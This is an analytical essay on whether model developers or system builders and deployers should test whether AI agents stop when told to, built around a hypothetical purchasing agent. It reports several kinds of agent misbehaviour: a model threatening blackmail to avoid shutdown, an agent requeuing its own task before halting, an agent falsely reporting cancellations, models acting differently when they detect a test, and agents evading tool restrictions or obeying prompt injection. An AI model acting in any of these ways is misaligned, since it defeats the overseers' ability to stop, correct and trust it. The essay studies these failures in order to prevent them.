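# Dividing responsibility for corrigibility testing of AI agent systems between model developers and deployers

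## What corrigibility testing covers and who builds an agent system

Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let authorised people stop, redirect or modify it, without resisting or working around them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* with future machines in mind. They reasoned that programmers can halt and rewrite ordinary faulty software at will, but that a system of human-level intelligence might be able to interfere. The question is now practical because businesses run AI agents, which Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe as AI systems that plan, call on outside tools and carry out chains of actions with reduced human involvement. Such agents process refunds, screen job applicants and handle invoices. Corrigibility testing tries to establish whether an agent will stop or change course when an authorised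 person tells it to. The company that trains the underlying model is often not the company that turns it into a working agent, and a stop order can fail in either company's part of the system.

### Three demands that a tester can observe

Soares and colleagues required four things of a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair a broken safety measure, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve their ability to correct it even while it creates new subsystems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps this last requirement, stating that sub-agents must themselves respect shutdown commands. Agents now routinely hand work to other agents, which seemed remote in 2015.

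Later papers changed the wording in ways that matter for testing. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) refers to "authorized parties" instead of programmers, and to changes to an agent's goals and constraints. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), a corrigible goal allows changes that people request through designated channels, and the method also covers overrides in the middle of an action. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the shutdown button with a shutdown request in any form, and makes the demand depend on circumstances because the right way to shut down may vary. For example, an agent halfway through a bank transfer should perhaps complete or reverse it before halting.

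Together these definitions give three requirements that a tester can check from outside the system. First, after an authorised instruction to stop, no part of the system may take any further action beyond what a safe halt requires. Second, when given a new task, the system must drop the old goal, including steps already under way, and pursue the new one. Third, when someone rewrites its instructions, withdraws a tool or replaces its model, the system must not undo the change, save a copy of the old version or carry on elsewhere under the old rules. Deception counts in a test as a way of failing one of these requirements, for instance when an agent falsely reports that it has cancelled an order.

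Testing whether an agent can tell who is authorised to stop it matters as much as testing whether it stops. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws a similar distinction. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want the model not to undermine properly sanctioned people who tell it to stop an action, but they add that this does not mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic. An agent that halted whenever an incoming email contained the word "stop" would pass a test that checked only whether it halts when told to, but saboteurs could halt it by sending an email.

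The reason to expect resistance at all is an argument about incentives. Soares and colleagues modelled an agent that maximises a utility function, a numerical score for how well each outcome serves its goals. Such an agent can pay a cost χ to interfere with its shutdown button. Let δ be the extra chance of staying switched on that the interference buys, v the value of carrying on afterwards, c the value that the agent's goals assign to shutting down, and p the chance that nobody would have pressed the button anyway. Interference pays whenever

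δ(v − c) > pχ.

The agent gains by guarding the button if the designers set c too low, and by getting someone to press it if they set c too high. Real agents may not behave this way. Thorstad objects that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals and still lose out to others, such as respect for what people want. The inequality is still useful to testers. An agent with nothing left to do has little to gain by continuing, so its prompt halt is weak evidence of how the same agent would respond in the middle of a job.

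### The model, the scaffold and the agent system

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A business turns it into an agent by adding software called a scaffold: a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before any request), tools, memory, permissions, retry logic and links to other agents. An agent system is one or more models together with their scaffold, as actually run. A "bare model" here means a trained model tested outside any product, with little more than a prompt and simple test tools.

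The line between a model and a system is hard to draw. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. Most of the official definitions derive from those of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that changed its description of a "model" between 2019 and 2024 from a representation of the outside world to the component that draws inferences. The paper proposes a narrow definition, in which a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. This includes the weights and any fine-tuning adapter, which is a small set of extra trained weights attached to a finished model. It excludes the system prompt, the sampling temperature and any database that the agent consults. A filter that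 screens inputs or outputs may or may not be part of the model, depending on whether it contains trained parameters. Agents, which include memory and tools, are systems under this definition.

Under this definition, a model cannot interact with the world on its own, so testers must add some interface to test it. A "model-level test" is therefore a test of a model inside a minimal system, with the result attributed to the model. Companies also often sell a model bundled with filters and prompts and call the whole package a model. As Sun and colleagues point out, OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and "System Cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind kept the title "Model Card" for a Gemini 3 Pro document that also describes product-level safety filtering. The title of such a document therefore doesn't reliably show whether a shutdown result describes the model or the system around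 it.

They leave open whether the tools available to an agent belong to the system. For a stop test, it makes sense to include every connected component that can act or restart work, since the stop has to take effect in all of them.

The boundary between model developer and deployer has already mattered in a criminal case. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the ability to write such text was inherent in the model, but the court looked instead at how they had modified the system prompts and configured the safety constraints. They have since appealed.

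### What a model's "yes" is evidence of

Some people have offered chat transcripts as evidence of corrigibility. The user types that they need to shut the model down to adjust its goals and asks whether that is all right, and the model says yes. John Wentworth (2023), in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, objected that nobody in such an exchange tries to shut anything down. The transcript contains only sentences about shutdown. The user's sentence is a symbol whose referent, the thing it stands for, is an event on a computer, and a user who wanted that event would clear the history or kill the process on the server.

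In Wentworth's post, which is written as a dialogue, the opponent reasonably replies that language can be connected to the world. An AutoGPT-style system turns a user's goal into a written plan and executes it by calling other software, so its words do lead to actions. Wentworth accepts this but still rejects the inference. The user of such a system would press a reset button without asking permission. The system might detect through a webcam that someone was about to switch it off, and its planning routines would pass a description of this to one another. Corrigibility then depends on what the system does next, rather than on how the model answers a question.

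The post also describes a test for corrigibility. A tester gives the system a goal, lets it run for a while and pauses it. In the place where the system stores summaries of new observations, the tester writes that the user is trying to shut it down. The tester then resumes the system, reads the plans it produces, and checks that it lets the shutdown happen. Wentworth would take a good result as clear evidence of some "corrigibility in the AutoGPT-style system", but not in the language model. Another system that uses the same model in a different way would need its own test. The experiment would also miss problems that don't show up in visible behaviour.

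A later reviewer of the post replied that people rely on words all the time, usually with good reason, and that symbols give some evidence about what they refer to. The reviewer had asked two Claude models to predict how an unnamed model behaved in a published experiment, and only one was right. The reply is fair, because a model that answered "no, I would prevent it" would be a worse component than one that answered "yes". But the strength of the evidence depends on how much the scaffold changes, which the transcript doesn't show.

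Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, use the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a model's responses to described situations carry over to its behaviour inside real scaffolds. They illustrate it with a model that is due for replacement. A questionnaire briefly lays out the facts and asks whether the model will secretly copy itself to avoid retirement. An agent in the same position receives lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office gossip, a file listing and one cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's update. Nobody poses the question or offers copying as an option. The agent would have to infer what the email implies, and could then act over many steps, with memory and feedback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that whether the assumption holds is still an open empirical question, though *Safety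 Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites several studies in which the configuration changed the measured safety.

Tests that give a model working tools and record what it does with them measure its actions, not just its words. But they still cover only the system the tester measured, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young observe that the company that trains a model neither develops nor controls most of the scaffolds that others put around it.

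### Developer, builder, deployer

This division of labour creates three roles. The model developer trains the model and offers it to others, the system builder builds an agent system on it, and the deployer uses that system under its own authority. The rough equivalents in EU law are the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the provider of an AI system and the deployer. Nannini and colleagues stress that an agent built on a third-party model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system, which carry different duties, and that the system's provider and deployer may be the same firm or different firms.

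In everyday use, "deployer" can mean either the business that builds an agent system or the one that uses it, and scholars also disagree on the term. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) applies "deployer" to the business that adapts a model for a particular use, and calls the EU AI Act's deployer the "user". Anthropic calls those who develop on its platform "operators". "Deployers should test shutdown" could therefore place the duty on the software company that wrote the retry logic, or on the clinic that bought the finished product and has never seen the code. From here on, "deployer" has only the AI Act's meaning.

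One firm can hold all three roles, as when a developer's staff use an agent the company built on its own model. When the roles are separate, each party knows different things. As Reed and colleagues describe the chain, developers understand their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how others will use the models. The businesses that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable. Those who use the adapted models understand their own use best, but may never hear of a failure found earlier in the chain. Some risks arise only when the parts interact, so no one can find them by examining a single part.

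### The purchasing agent

Suppose a retailer rents access to a language model and builds a purchasing agent on it. The retailer is both system builder and deployer. A coordinating agent divides the work among four sub-agents, which forecast demand, collect suppliers' quotes, place orders and check deliveries. All five run on the same rented model. A job queue holds their tasks and restarts any task that is interrupted, so that a network fault does not lose an order. The purchasing staff have a stop button.

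| Part | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training | Developer | Developer |
| Model version in service | Developer; the retailer picks from the versions on offer | Developer; the retailer sees the version's name and whatever the developer publishes |
| System prompts of the five agents | Retailer's engineers | Retailer; the developer handles the text on its servers |
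| Tools, spending limits and supplier log-ins | Retailer's engineers | Retailer; the developer's servers carry the model's requests to use a tool, not the effects |
| Job queue and restart rule | Retailer's engineers | Retailer |
| Stop button | Retailer's engineers build it, purchasing staff press it | Retailer |
| Suppliers' ordering systems | Suppliers | Suppliers; the retailer sees confirmations |

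If the retailer had bought the agent from a software company, that company would take over the engineers' rows, and the purchasing staff might see little more than the button.

Suppose a buyer notices far too many garden chairs on order and presses the stop button. The button shuts down the coordinating agent and interrupts the sub-agent that is placing the orders. The queue detects an interrupted task and restarts it. The orders continue, even though the model would have agreed to a shutdown every time if asked beforehand.

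This is arguably not a failure of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues held that corrigibility problems arise only in agents with enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider, say, disabling the shutdown code. A restart rule cannot do that, so on their view the unwanted orders for garden chairs result from an ordinary software bug. In practice, though, a coordinating agent with permission to write to the queue can put its own task back before it halts, and the buyer sees the same unwanted orders. A system-level test records a failure to stop in both cases and leaves the cause for later investigation. The cause matters for the repair, because the retailer's engineers can rewrite a restart rule or withdraw a permission, but only the developer can change how it trains the model.

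Three questions about this arrangement are in dispute. The first is whether the developer, which knows the model, or the retailer, which has the queue, should test whether the purchasing agent stops. The second is who must test again when the developer replaces the model or the retailer adds a fifth sub-agent. The third is how much the developer should publish about the conditions under which its model complied with requests to stop, so that the retailer can judge whether the result applies to its own system.

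## Two opposed views: the model developer should test, or whoever builds and runs the system should

If a regulator could make only one company responsible for checking that the purchasing agent stops when told to, it would have to choose between the company that trained the model and the retailer that built and runs the system. Most people who write about agents would give both companies some of the work, but their arguments lean towards one or the other, and the two sides are easier to weigh separately.

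### The case for testing by the developer

On this view, resistance to correction comes from training, so the company that trained the model should test for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic placed Claude in a simulated company, with access to internal email and instructions to advance a broad goal, such as American industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from the emails that the company's leaders planned to shut it down. It reasoned that it could not advance its goal while offline, and it threatened to disclose personal information from the emails unless the leaders cancelled the shutdown. The model itself produced the threat, although the scaffold supplied the goal and the email access. OpenAI's frontier governance framework similarly defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut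 down a model.

This reading understates the role of the mailbox, which held the shutdown plan, the compromising information and the means of making the threat. Without it, the same model could not have blackmailed anyone. A supporter of developer testing can reply that removing the mailbox only hides the tendency, and that some other customer will provide one. Restrictions in the scaffold may also fail against a model that looks for ways around them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that is not allowed to take some action itself but can send email, so it persuades someone outside the company to take the action instead. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Some failures to stop begin in the model, but whether they appear and how much harm they do depend on the scaffold.

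Developers can also train the behaviour they want. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. In a submission to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice its rate in the simplest ones. The company takes this as a sign that the model is at least partly calibrated to its own uncertainty, but concedes that product design also affects the figure. Asking before acting is closely related to corrigibility, and these results suggest that a developer can instil such a habit and measure it in real use. They don't show that Claude stops when told to, since an agent could ask many questions and still complete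 an order after the buyer has pressed stop.

Developers can also see more of how a model works than their customers can. A company that rents out a model holds the weights, can probe the model's internal activity and can read its full reasoning trace, the working text that the model produces before it acts. Its customers see only as much of this as the company chooses to show them. This matters because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, recent research indicates that agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they don't. When an agent halts promptly, someone reading the trace may find a remark that the situation looks like a test, which someone watching from outside would miss. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that a builder who must help people oversee an agent needs detailed information about how the model behaves, and will probably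 not have it.

How far a trace can be trusted is another matter. Shavit and colleagues warned that models do not always rely on their written reasoning, so that reading it may give a false sense of security, and Reed and colleagues repeated the warning in 2026. A stop test also requires no access to the weights. The retailer can press the button during a run of orders and count how many go out afterwards. What the retailer lacks is a way to retrain a model that resists, though it could rent a different one. (A builder that uses a model with openly published weights can inspect and retrain it, so the argument is weaker there.)

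The efficiency argument is probably the best known of the developer-side arguments. Gardhouse and colleagues hold that some agent risks are better dealt with once, in the model, than by every firm that builds on it. Applied to stop orders, the argument has some arithmetic behind it. Suppose a model ignores one stop order in a thousand. A tester needs about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once:

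1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If a fault appears about once in 1,000 trials, a retailer that runs 50 trials has a 95% chance of missing it. A developer could run 3,000 trials once and tell every customer the result, whereas a thousand builders testing separately would need three million trials in total to be equally sure. Shavit and colleagues add that rare faults in widely used models matter because systems with similar training tend to fail in similar ways. A company with only enough staff to handle the 1% of cases in which its chatbot usually fails could not cope if every case failed at once.

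But Gardhouse and colleagues use examples other than shutdown: an agent's capacity to reproduce sensitive training data and to generate prohibited content. Both failures consist of text, and a memorised medical record is the same whichever product outputs it. But a stop order has to pass through queues, tools and other agents before anything halts. Gardhouse and colleagues also hold that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular agent architecture, set of tools and operating environment, and conclude that nobody can complete risk management for agents entirely upstream.

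Another problem is that the 3,000 trials measure how often the model ignores a stop order in the developer's test set-up, while the retailer needs to know the rate in its own. The developer could partly address this by running the trials in several common scaffolds and reporting the rate in each. Even a rough figure would help a retailer choose between two models. That is a good reason for developers to test, but it does little to justify excusing builders from testing.

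The remaining argument for having the model developer test is that builders lack the skill and money to do it. Anthropic told CAISI that a realistic assessment of an agent takes "a bespoke engineering effort every time", and that such assessments therefore rarely happen. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto their customers, which works badly when the customers have no practical control over the source of the risk.

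How much skill a builder needs depends on the test. A firm that can connect five agents to a job queue can surely press a stop button and watch the order book. Shavit and colleagues describe an early OpenAI customer that was building an agent on GPT-4 to troubleshoot cloud services. The customer divided the agent's work into gathering information, calculating and reasoning, and wrote a separate evaluation for each. This took only ordinary engineering, but it didn't show whether the agent would chain the steps together reliably. It is much harder to find out whether an agent is stalling, or halting only because it has noticed a test, and the developer has a real advantage in doing so.

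Explicit defenders of developer-only testing are hard to find, but the view is more visible in practice. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of how auditors examine AI systems with many connected parts, cites a 2025 finding that 57.3% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system. The review treats this imbalance as a problem. It may have arisen simply because researchers can get access to a model far more easily than to a retailer's purchasing system.

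### The case for testing by the builder and deployer

The opposite view, that whoever builds and runs the system should test it, starts from who makes the choices about that system. Anthropic's submission to CAISI divides an agent into the model, its tools, the harness (the software that manages prompts and runs the model in a loop) and the environment that sets the outer limits. The company says most security evaluation concentrates on the model, although the harness and the environment determine what an agent can do once something has gone wrong. Its example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A model that follows them can do a great deal of damage if it has broad access to files and a store of passwords, but does little in a closed environment with few tools.

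The same reasoning applies to stopping the agents. If the retailer's button also cancels the agents' supplier log-ins, a model that ignores the stop command cannot place any more orders. The retailer decides whether the button does this, and a developer testing the model would never learn of it.

Builders who use ready-made agent kits must still make such decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares what several kits supply with what their users must add. OpenAI's kit includes checks on inputs and outputs, a record of each run and a formal way for one agent to hand work to another. The builder must still narrow an agent's permissions when it takes over a task and enforce limits on individual actions. Anthropic's kit includes a permission system but also leaves it to the builder to narrow permissions between agents. In the purchasing example, a sub-agent that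 inherits the coordinating agent's full permissions may keep ordering after the coordinating agent has halted. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, says more generally in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that unsafe configuration opens paths to data and accounts that the model's safety filters were never meant to guard.

In OpenAI's 2023 white paper, Shavit and colleagues also placed much of the duty to provide a working shutdown on the "system deployer", their term for the party that builds and operates the system, which is mostly the system builder. They suggested that society could require the deployer to ensure that a user can shut an agent down gracefully at any time, either completely or by withdrawing one kind of power, such as its financial credentials, and that any sub-agents should stop too. They also thought that either the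 deployer or the user should assess whether an agent suits its task, and saw few better methods than testing the whole agent in conditions close to real use.

The paper is less definite about resistance to shutdown. It says either the developer or the builder might design the agent to put a requested shutdown above its other goals. It leaves open which evaluations to expect of the developer, but suggests the system's tendency to act in line with its user's goals as a candidate, because such a check would be useful everywhere. The paper therefore supports the view that the builder should test the stop mechanism, but not the view that the builder should test the model's willingness to stop.

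A builder's restrictions cover only the routes the builder thought of, and agents find others. Anthropic describes an agent without email access that discovers it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budgets and offer letters. Nothing in either system has malfunctioned. Likewise, the retailer's ordering tool might be switched off while the sub-agent that collects quotes can still write to suppliers, and a supplier might treat a warmly worded request for a quote as an order. A model that doesn't look for such routes would help, as a critic who favors testing by the developer would argue, but this route exists because the retailer gave the agent a quotes tool, and only a test with that tool connected would find it.

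Whoever builds and runs the system also has the advantage of knowing its setting. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) contrasts today's general-purpose models with older AI built for a single purpose, where developer and user often worked together and could both foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model may never meet the firms that use it. An office vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run shows how much the setting can matter. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the second version performed much better than the first in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Nobody had asked it to shut down, so the episode is evidence about reliability and only by analogy about corrigibility.

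The right way to stop an agent also varies between businesses. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that someone switches off while it is arranging a five-person meeting, after it has sent two invitations. They propose that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a message telling the two guests that the meeting may not happen. How to safely halt an agent that buys goods depends on which suppliers accept cancellations and which keep the deposit, information that the purchasing staff have and the developer has no way to get.

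Builders do not always know the setting either. A software company that sells the same purchasing agent to three hundred retailers knows roughly as little about each retailer's setting as the model developer knows about the software company's. Under the builder-side view, the software company can then test the restart rule and the button before the sale, but the retailer has to test the button again with its own suppliers connected. Government advice also favours checks by the organisations that install agents. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising guidance that several agencies issued in May 2026, lists among the best practices testing agents in a separate environment before they go live, confirming their privileges and preventing them from changing those privileges. According to the summary, organisations should also not let the AI decide when to check in with a person. Anthropic trains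 Claude to make this decision, though it presents the habit as an addition to other controls.

A model developer cannot test systems that have not been built yet, and most of the agents that will use a model are built after its release. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the kits for building agents change every quarter. A builder with twenty optional tools can assemble more than a million different sets of them, before choosing any prompts or permissions.

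Developers do test whole systems, however. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an agent with a web browser, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI, when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse, the tests ranged from single model responses to the finished product. Anthropic first released its browser agent to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned to build further safeguards. In each case the developer had also built the system, so these examples show that developers can test whole systems, but not that anyone does so for customers' systems. Anthropic told CAISI that existing benchmarks for agent security tend to test models in isolation, in environments that look nothing like real deployments.

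A developer could improve on this by testing a few common designs, such as a single agent with tools, a coordinating agent with several sub-agents, and an agent that can write to its job queue. Testing the last design might well reveal a model that saves its own task before halting, but it would not reveal the retailer's restart rule, which is specific to that company's software.

The practical arguments rest on the principle that the more control a party has over how an AI system is designed or functions, the more responsibility it should carry for preventing harm. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes this as one of four grounds for dividing duties, alongside foreseeability, benefit and capability. A model developer cannot ensure that someone is available to intervene in another organisation's business, so Teichmann assigns that duty to the organisation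 running the system.

The same principle gives developers duties too, because they control the model's design, its training data and its built-in safety mechanisms. Control alone therefore can't justify making the builder do all the testing, and Teichmann does not argue that it does. Reed and colleagues, drawing on other scholars' work, add that holding a party accountable makes sense only if it has both knowledge and control. In the case of the purchasing agent, neither company has both. Reed and colleagues conclude that a business using AI in a regulated activity should remain primarily responsible, while regulators consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

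### Commercial interest on both sides

Model developers have an obvious reason to favour the builder-side case. If a failure to stop counts as a configuration error, the customer pays for the testing and probably for the damage. For customers who host an agent's working environment themselves, Anthropic's *Security model* lists the quality of that environment and its network restrictions among their responsibilities, and states that Anthropic does not inspect or verify what they set up. Anthropic remains responsible for the parts it runs, including the integrity of the work queue. In the garden-chair example the queue belonged to the retailer, but on this service it might be the developer's responsibility. Control depends on the product a customer buys, so a rule that always made the builder responsible for the queue would sometimes pick the wrong company.

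Anthropic's submission to CAISI also argues against prescriptive technical mandates and warns that heavy restrictions could harm the US economy. The Frontier Model Forum represents companies with similar interests. Microsoft, which sells both models and agent products, provided funding for the research by Reed and colleagues, although they take responsibility for its views. These interests don't refute the arguments. The claim that a closed environment limits the damage from a bad decision is true of software no matter who makes it. It even creates work for Anthropic, which sells its own agents, and *Trustworthy agents in practice* says that shared standards and benchmarks do not replace the work developers have to do.

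Anthropic's statement that market incentives broadly favour better security, because large customers demand it, is more doubtful. Small customers may not demand it, and Shavit and colleagues expected that competing firms might cut back on monitoring agents, which costs money, in order to offer lower prices. Testing also costs money, so builders save money whenever people accept that the developer's tests are enough.

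### What each arrangement would find in the purchasing agent

The retailer's system could fail to stop properly in several ways, and the two arrangements would find different ones.

| Failure | Only the developer tests | Only the retailer tests |
|---|---|---|
| The queue restarts an interrupted order | Misses it, because the queue is the retailer's | Finds it the first time someone presses the button during an order |
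| The coordinating agent puts its own task back in the queue before it halts | May find the tendency, if a test scaffold includes a queue that the agent can write to | Finds it if it happens often; can withdraw the permission but not retrain the model |
| The model ignores one stop order in a thousand | Probably finds it in 3,000 trials, if the rate is similar in the test scaffold | Probably misses it in 50 trials |
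| The model halts only when it recognises a test | May find signs in the reasoning trace | Misses it, unless the trial looks like ordinary business |
| An agent reports that it has cancelled an order when it has not | May find a general tendency to misreport | Finds it by comparing the report with the supplier's confirmations |
| A halt in mid-order leaves a deposit paid and no goods coming | Misses it | Finds it if the test includes a supplier that keeps deposits |

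The restart rule fails every time, so the retailer can find the fault by pressing the button once, without statistics or special knowledge of AI. No amount of testing by the developer would uncover it. But finding a tendency that appears once in a thousand stop orders takes money, patience and ideally a view of the model's reasoning. Scaffold faults often appear every time and model faults are often rare, although a restart rule that applies only when two tasks overlap could be rare too. This difference is the best practical reason to reject both arrangements in their pure form and ask how the parties might split the work.

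The table omits a weakness in the retailer's tests. The retailer will probably replace its suppliers with dummy accounts, so that testing whether the agents stop ordering doesn't risk a real order for four hundred garden chairs. The agents then run in a system that is close to the real one but not identical. A model that has encountered real suppliers may also detect something unusual in a dummy supplier that confirms every order within a second. The problem is worse for the developer, because it has to invent the whole company.

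A deployer that finds a fault also may not be able to fix it. Suppose the retailer discovers that the coordinating agent sometimes saves its own task. It can withdraw the agent's permission to write to the queue, but it will then lose orders whenever the network fails. If the agent starts asking a sub-agent to save the task instead, the retailer can block that too, but the agent may keep finding other routes. The developer could retrain the model and spare its other customers the same problem, but someone has to report the fault to it first.

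### Where the disagreement is about facts

Much of the disagreement would disappear if people knew how consistently a model obeys a stop order when the software around it changes. If a model that halts reliably in the developer's scaffolds halts about as reliably in the retailer's, the efficiency argument is strong, and the retailer needs to check little more than its own queue and button. If the rate varies widely between scaffolds, the developer's 3,000 trials mostly show how the model behaves in the developer's scaffolds. Several experiments bear on this question.

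It would also help to know where real failures to stop come from. Someone who expects most of them to resemble the restart rule will want builders to test, and someone who expects blackmail will want developers to, but neither has a good count of these failures. Anthropic drew the security threats in its submission from its own research and simulated attacks, not from observed incidents, and called this the usual order for a technology at such an early stage. Its list therefore shows little about how often each threat occurs.

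The two sides also disagree about what an ordinary builder can do. In their submissions, developers tend to describe builders as firms that can evaluate a harness if given decent tools, while Reed and colleagues stress that these firms are often small and less capable. A researcher could settle much of this by giving fifty such firms an agent with a known fault in its stop mechanism, counting how many find it, and then repeating the trial with a fault in the model.

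Responsibility for testing is hardest to assign when the model can recognise tests, because this affects the value of everyone's evidence. If models behave differently when they detect a test, a developer's laboratory results may be too favourable, and the retailer's trial in a working business could be more accurate. But if such behaviour can be reliably detected only from reasoning traces or internal activity that the retailer never sees, the retailer could not tell whether its own trial was affected too.

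## A third view: split the testing and require the parties to share information and access

On the third view, the developer and the deployer each run the tests they are best placed to run, share their findings, and give each other access where a test requires it. A retailer can discover a faulty restart rule by pressing a button, and a developer has the resources to run the thousands of trials that expose a rare fault in a model, but neither can easily do the other's job. Gardhouse and colleagues, Reed and colleagues and Teichmann all lean toward this view. It is difficult to put into practice because someone has to decide who is responsible for each test, and companies with different interests have to report their own failures to one another.

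### Four grounds for dividing the tests

If responsibility follows control, the first of Teichmann's four grounds, the retailer is responsible for the queue, the permissions and the stop button, and the developer for the model's trained habits. Control doesn't settle who should test whether the coordinating agent puts its own task back in the queue, because that failure requires both a habit the developer controls and a permission the retailer controls.

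Under the foreseeability principle, a duty falls on the party that can reasonably foresee and prevent a harm. Developers can foresee general risks, such as a model's usefulness for writing malware, while a hospital can foresee that its doctors will rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool. A developer that has seen its model resist shutdown in a simulated office can foresee that some customer's agent will do the same. But only the retailer's engineers can foresee that a queue built to restart interrupted tasks will also restart a task that a buyer stopped on purpose.

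The benefit principle holds that whoever profits from an AI system should bear a matching share of the cost of making it safe, much like the rule that polluters pay. The developer earns fees from the purchasing agent and the retailer saves on staff, so the principle is more useful for deciding who should pay for testing than who should do it. It also guards against complacency. Teichmann warns that if only providers had duties, deployers might use AI recklessly because someone else had certified it. For example, a retailer told that the model passed its shutdown tests may never test its own shutdown button.

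Capability covers skill, money and technical access. A small firm that adapts an open model for a narrow purpose can't be expected to retrain it, but it can document the model's limits and test it for that purpose. By this standard, the developer should run the 3,000 trials and read the reasoning traces, and the retailer should test the stop button with its own suppliers connected.

For doubtful cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the aspect in question and who can fix it. When the coordinating agent saves its own task, the answer is both companies. Teichmann concludes that this framework prevents anyone from escaping responsibility by "pointing fingers". That seems too optimistic, because the two companies would first have to agree on whether the agent or the restart rule brought the order back, and the evidence is split between the retailer's queue log and the developer's servers.

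### The many-hands problem

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a many-hands problem, in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so scattered that no participant sees the whole risk or answers for it. The EU AI Act reflects this problem by giving each role its own duties. But in their reading, it also assumes that companies further down the chain can manage risks using what companies further up tell them. That assumption fails when the information comes too late or has too little detail. Even good information may not be enough, since a firm that has to oversee an agent also needs the technical means to monitor and override it. For example, a retailer that learns from a bulletin that the model sometimes restarts its own tasks still needs a log of which agent wrote to the queue.

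A warning may never reach the retailer for several reasons. Reed and colleagues mention suppliers that keep a risk confidential, suppliers that don't know they have created one, and risks that appear only when the parts are combined. A duty to disclose helps with confidentiality but not with risks that nobody has found yet. To find those risks, the companies have to test the combined system and compare results. Reed and colleagues also doubt that customers can get the information just by contracting for it, because they would have to know what to ask for. A retailer that doesn't know models can recognise tests, for example, won't ask whether this one does.

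The hardest case for Gardhouse and colleagues is the companies whose tools an agent uses, which are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. In the purchasing example, these are the suppliers that run the ordering systems. If a supplier shortens its cancellation period from a day to ten minutes, the safe way to halt an order changes, and the supplier may not know that an AI agent is placing the orders. The problem grows when the supplier also uses an agent, because the behaviour of two interacting agents depends on facts that no single company has. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body could pool what companies already report. This would help to spot patterns across many businesses, though probably too late for the first retailer affected.

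### What would have to pass between the companies

The exchange would begin before the retailer builds anything. The developer would describe the known failures to stop and the conditions in which it tested for them, including the model version, prompts, tools and number of trials. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, lists similar items that a supplier might provide: the risks it has identified, the scope of its tests, how performance varies between settings, and what may cause performance to deteriorate. The last item may be the most useful for stop orders. The retailer would need to know, for example, if the model reliably obeyed a stop order from a person but often ignored one that another agent had passed on.

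The retailer would then describe its scaffold to the developer, including the queue and which agents can write to it. It could do this without revealing its suppliers' prices or the full text of its prompts. The developer could tell from the description whether it had tested anything similar. If many customers were building agents with queues, the developer could add a queue to its own test scaffolds.

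Next, the retailer needs access for testing. A useful trial requires a model version that stays fixed while the trial runs, and a usage allowance large enough for several hundred interrupted orders. The retailer may also need the developer's help to interpret an odd result, since it doesn't see the full reasoning trace. (The amended Article 25 of the AI Act requires comparable help from a system's first provider in some cases.)

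Later, the developer would have to announce each new model version in advance. Schnurr distinguishes between "push", where the party that holds information sends it unasked, and "pull", where the other party requests it. The developer has to push news of version changes, because a customer can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of. Pull suits questions specific to a customer's business, such as whether the model treats "pause all orders" differently from "stop".

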